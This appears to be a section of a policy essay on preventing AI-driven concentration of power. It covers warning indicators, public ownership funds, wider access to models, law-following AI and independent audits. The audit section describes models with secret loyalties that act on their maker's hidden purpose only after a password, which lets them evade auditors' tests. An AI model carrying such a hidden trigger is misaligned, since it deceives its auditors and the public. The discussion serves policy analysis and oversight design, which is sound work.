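| Number of essential public services that would fail within a month if one supplier left | Contracts, and exercises in which staff work without the supplier | Secret contracts; several contractors may resell the same model |
| Months between the best internal model and the best public one | Outside evaluators who give both the same tests | Companies can refuse access or hold a model back; tests become too easy |

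The first indicator would already have exceeded a trigger of five percentage points in ten years, because the five largest owners' share rose by eight points in less than two years. That rise is a good reason to ask who decides how those computers are used, which the ownership figures don't show, but it doesn't prove that power is concentrating dangerously.

The share of tax revenue from the ten largest taxpayers is a better early warning than the number of taxpayers who together provide half of it. That number can stay in the thousands for decades, then suddenly fall to a dozen when a few companies' payments approach half of the total.

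Dependence on suppliers is the easiest of the four to test directly. A ministry can switch off a supplier's system for a day and see which payments stop. This will cause some disruption and annoy people, but hospitals already rehearse power cuts for the same reason.

The gap between internal and public models has to be measured in months because, as Kokotajlo's correction implies, the same lead in test scores represents less time when progress is faster. If public models gain 12 points a year on a test and a company's internal model is nine points ahead, the gap is about nine months. Publishing the exact figure could show competitors and hostile states how much they would gain by stealing the model, so evaluators might give the figure to a legislative committee immediately and publish it a year later.

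### Shared ownership of AI capital

If owners receive a growing part of all income, one remedy is to make more people owners. Alaska has done this with oil through a public fund that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. A similar fund for AI could buy shares in AI companies or collect them as a tax.

If the public owns a fixed stake in a growing group, this only delays the rise in the private owners' share of income by a set number of years. Suppose a public fund owns 20% of the group in the worked example and pays out everything it earns, and the group grows as fast as before. By year 33, the public would receive a tenth of all income through the fund, which would make a great difference to most people's lives. But the private owners' share would reach any given level only about three years later than without the fund. Even a 50% stake would delay it by only ten years.

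Control depends on who votes the fund's shares. If nobody does, private owners with just over 40% of all the shares can outvote the other private owners. If ministers do, they gain a say in what the company builds and a financial reason to shield it from competitors. When the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters, so its stake gave the public little control. Citizens could elect the fund's managers directly, though turnout might be low.

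Buying a fifth of a company worth $1 trillion would cost a shared-ownership fund $200 billion at market prices, and taking the shares as a tax may drive companies abroad. Shared ownership is a promising way to spread income, and it goes further than the Windfall Clause, which relies on voluntary gifts. But it is a weak check on power unless the fund is independent of both the government and the companies.

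### Wider access to computing power and models

Governments can also pay for computers for universities and small companies to use, but scale is a problem. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which provide about 0.3% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of that year. It is very useful for research, including safety research, but nobody could use it to keep up with the leading developers. Building public computers also adds to the chipmakers' profits.

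Access to finished models is cheaper and affects power more directly. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties would be good candidates, because they have to judge how a government uses the same systems.

Dispersal can also spread dangerous capabilities. If each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance a year of misusing it or having it stolen, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 5% with five organisations and 39% with fifty. Supervised access, in which outsiders use a model on the developer's computers but can't copy it, removes much of the danger of theft. But it also lets the developer cut outsiders off, so whoever decides on access should have to give notice and reasons for ending it.

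Reducing one of the two dangers can increase the other, and no single rule resolves this conflict. Wide access is better for models that write code or explain the law. For a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, access should probably be limited to a few dozen vetted institutions.

### AI systems that obey the law

Cotra proposes that AI models should obey the law rather than whoever commands them. The proposal is meant for situations where a ruler gives an unlawful order and no human is left to refuse it. Davidson and colleagues would add published rules on how governments and companies may use AI, with technical measures to enforce them.

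In the earlier example, an order needed 100 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing. Suppose three AI models replace them, the order needs all three, and each has a 60% chance of refusing an unlawful order. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.4³, or about 6%, which is slightly better protection than fifty people gave. If they share training data and make the same mistakes, the chance that all of them obey could be as high as 40%. Using different suppliers helps only if somebody has checked that their models make different mistakes.

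The proposal has problems that its supporters tend to pass over. Laws are vague, and a model that refuses a lawful order in a war could get people killed. Somebody has to interpret the law for the model, and that person may hold more power than the commander. The worst problem for slow change is that a ruler who controls parliament can make each step legal before taking it. Hungary lowered its judges' retirement age by law, so an AI assistant that always obeyed the law would have helped write the letters telling judges to retire.

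A short list of forbidden acts would be more reliable than a general duty to obey the law. It could include using force to prevent an election and hiding a system's real instructions from its auditors. Changing the list should require the consent of people who don't answer to the same superior, such as a judge and a committee with opposition members. These rules would make the last few steps of executive aggrandizement harder to automate, but they wouldn't stop it.

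### Independent audits

Someone has to check that companies and governments obey all these rules. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for secret loyalties in AI systems, and they want governments to oversee the leading developers more closely.

Auditors need access to the training data, the record of who changed what, and the staff who did the work, as well as the finished model. If a model serves its maker's hidden purpose only after receiving a particular password, auditors who don't know the password can run a million tests on it and find nothing. With the wider access, an audit that finds nothing is much stronger evidence that the model has no hidden purpose, though it still isn't proof.

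Financial auditing shows the risk of letting companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Andersen in 2002. An AI auditor has the same conflict of interest if its next contract depends on the company it is examining. Funding audits through a levy on all large developers, and having a public body assign the auditors, would remove that conflict but add some bureaucracy.

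Government audits would also give the state new powers over AI companies that might one day need to refuse its demands. A government that can send auditors into any AI company can learn its secrets, harass companies it dislikes, or demand changes in return for a good report. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a practical concern. Auditors should therefore report to the legislature and the courts as well as to ministers, and should have no power to alter a model. Their authority should expire every few years unless the legislature votes to renew it. They should also audit the government's own systems, because the most likely ways for power to become concentrated in a very small group involve a head of state.
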